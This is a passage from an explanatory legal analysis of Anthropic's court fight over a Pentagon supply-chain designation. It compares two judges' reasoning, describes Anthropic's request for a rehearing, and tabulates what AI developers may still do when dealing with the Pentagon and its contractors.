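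Part of the disagreement also comes from what each court was judging. Lin was considering a boycott by every military contractor and a ban that reached the housing finance agency. A failed software negotiation doesn't explain those actions well. Katsas was considering only the Pentagon's removal of a product from its own supply chain, which is roughly what a disappointed customer might do anyway. Lin also put the burden of proof on the government, which had to show that it would have acted without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to show that the speech was the cause.

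### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the panel or all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

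Some outside lawyers think Anthropic's request for a rehearing has a good chance. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress had described the threats that worried it. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, though, and full rehearings are rare. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, so the September ruling stands for now.

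### What a developer may still do

Neither court held that a developer must sell to the Pentagon, or that proposing limits is unlawful. The risk begins when the Pentagon has the product, or might receive it through another contractor, and the developer still wants a say in how it works.

| What the developer does | Its position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Declines to sell | No court has found a duty to supply, and the Defense Production Act remains untested |
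| Offers a model with limits on its use | The Pentagon may turn it down and buy elsewhere |
| Builds refusals into a model that the Pentagon uses | The Pentagon may exclude it under the 2018 law, whatever its motives |
| Criticises the government's policy on AI | The First Amendment protects this, but in Washington the company must prove that the criticism caused any penalty |
| Sells to defence contractors for civilian work | The government concedes that it had no power to forbid this |

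Contractors' freedom to use Claude outside Pentagon work is weaker in practice than in law. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude for payroll breaks no rule, but may find dropping the model simpler than proving that it isn't used on any Pentagon project. A designation can therefore have some of the same effect as the boycott that Lin struck down.

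Anthropic was also unusually able to afford a refusal, because it had large revenues from ordinary businesses and could pay for two lawsuits at once. A start-up that depends on defence contracts could go bankrupt before a court heard its case, so it is likely to accept "any lawful use" without argument. The public will then never learn which uses it would have preferred to forbid.

The Pentagon's power to punish a developer depends on having other suppliers. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each insisted on the same two exceptions, Hegseth could not have designated all four without giving up the best American models. They might have had to decide this separately, since competitors who agree on whom to supply can face antitrust problems. But a developer that publishes its terms makes it easier for others to adopt them. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, made within three days of the designation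 order, moved closer to one of Anthropic's exceptions.
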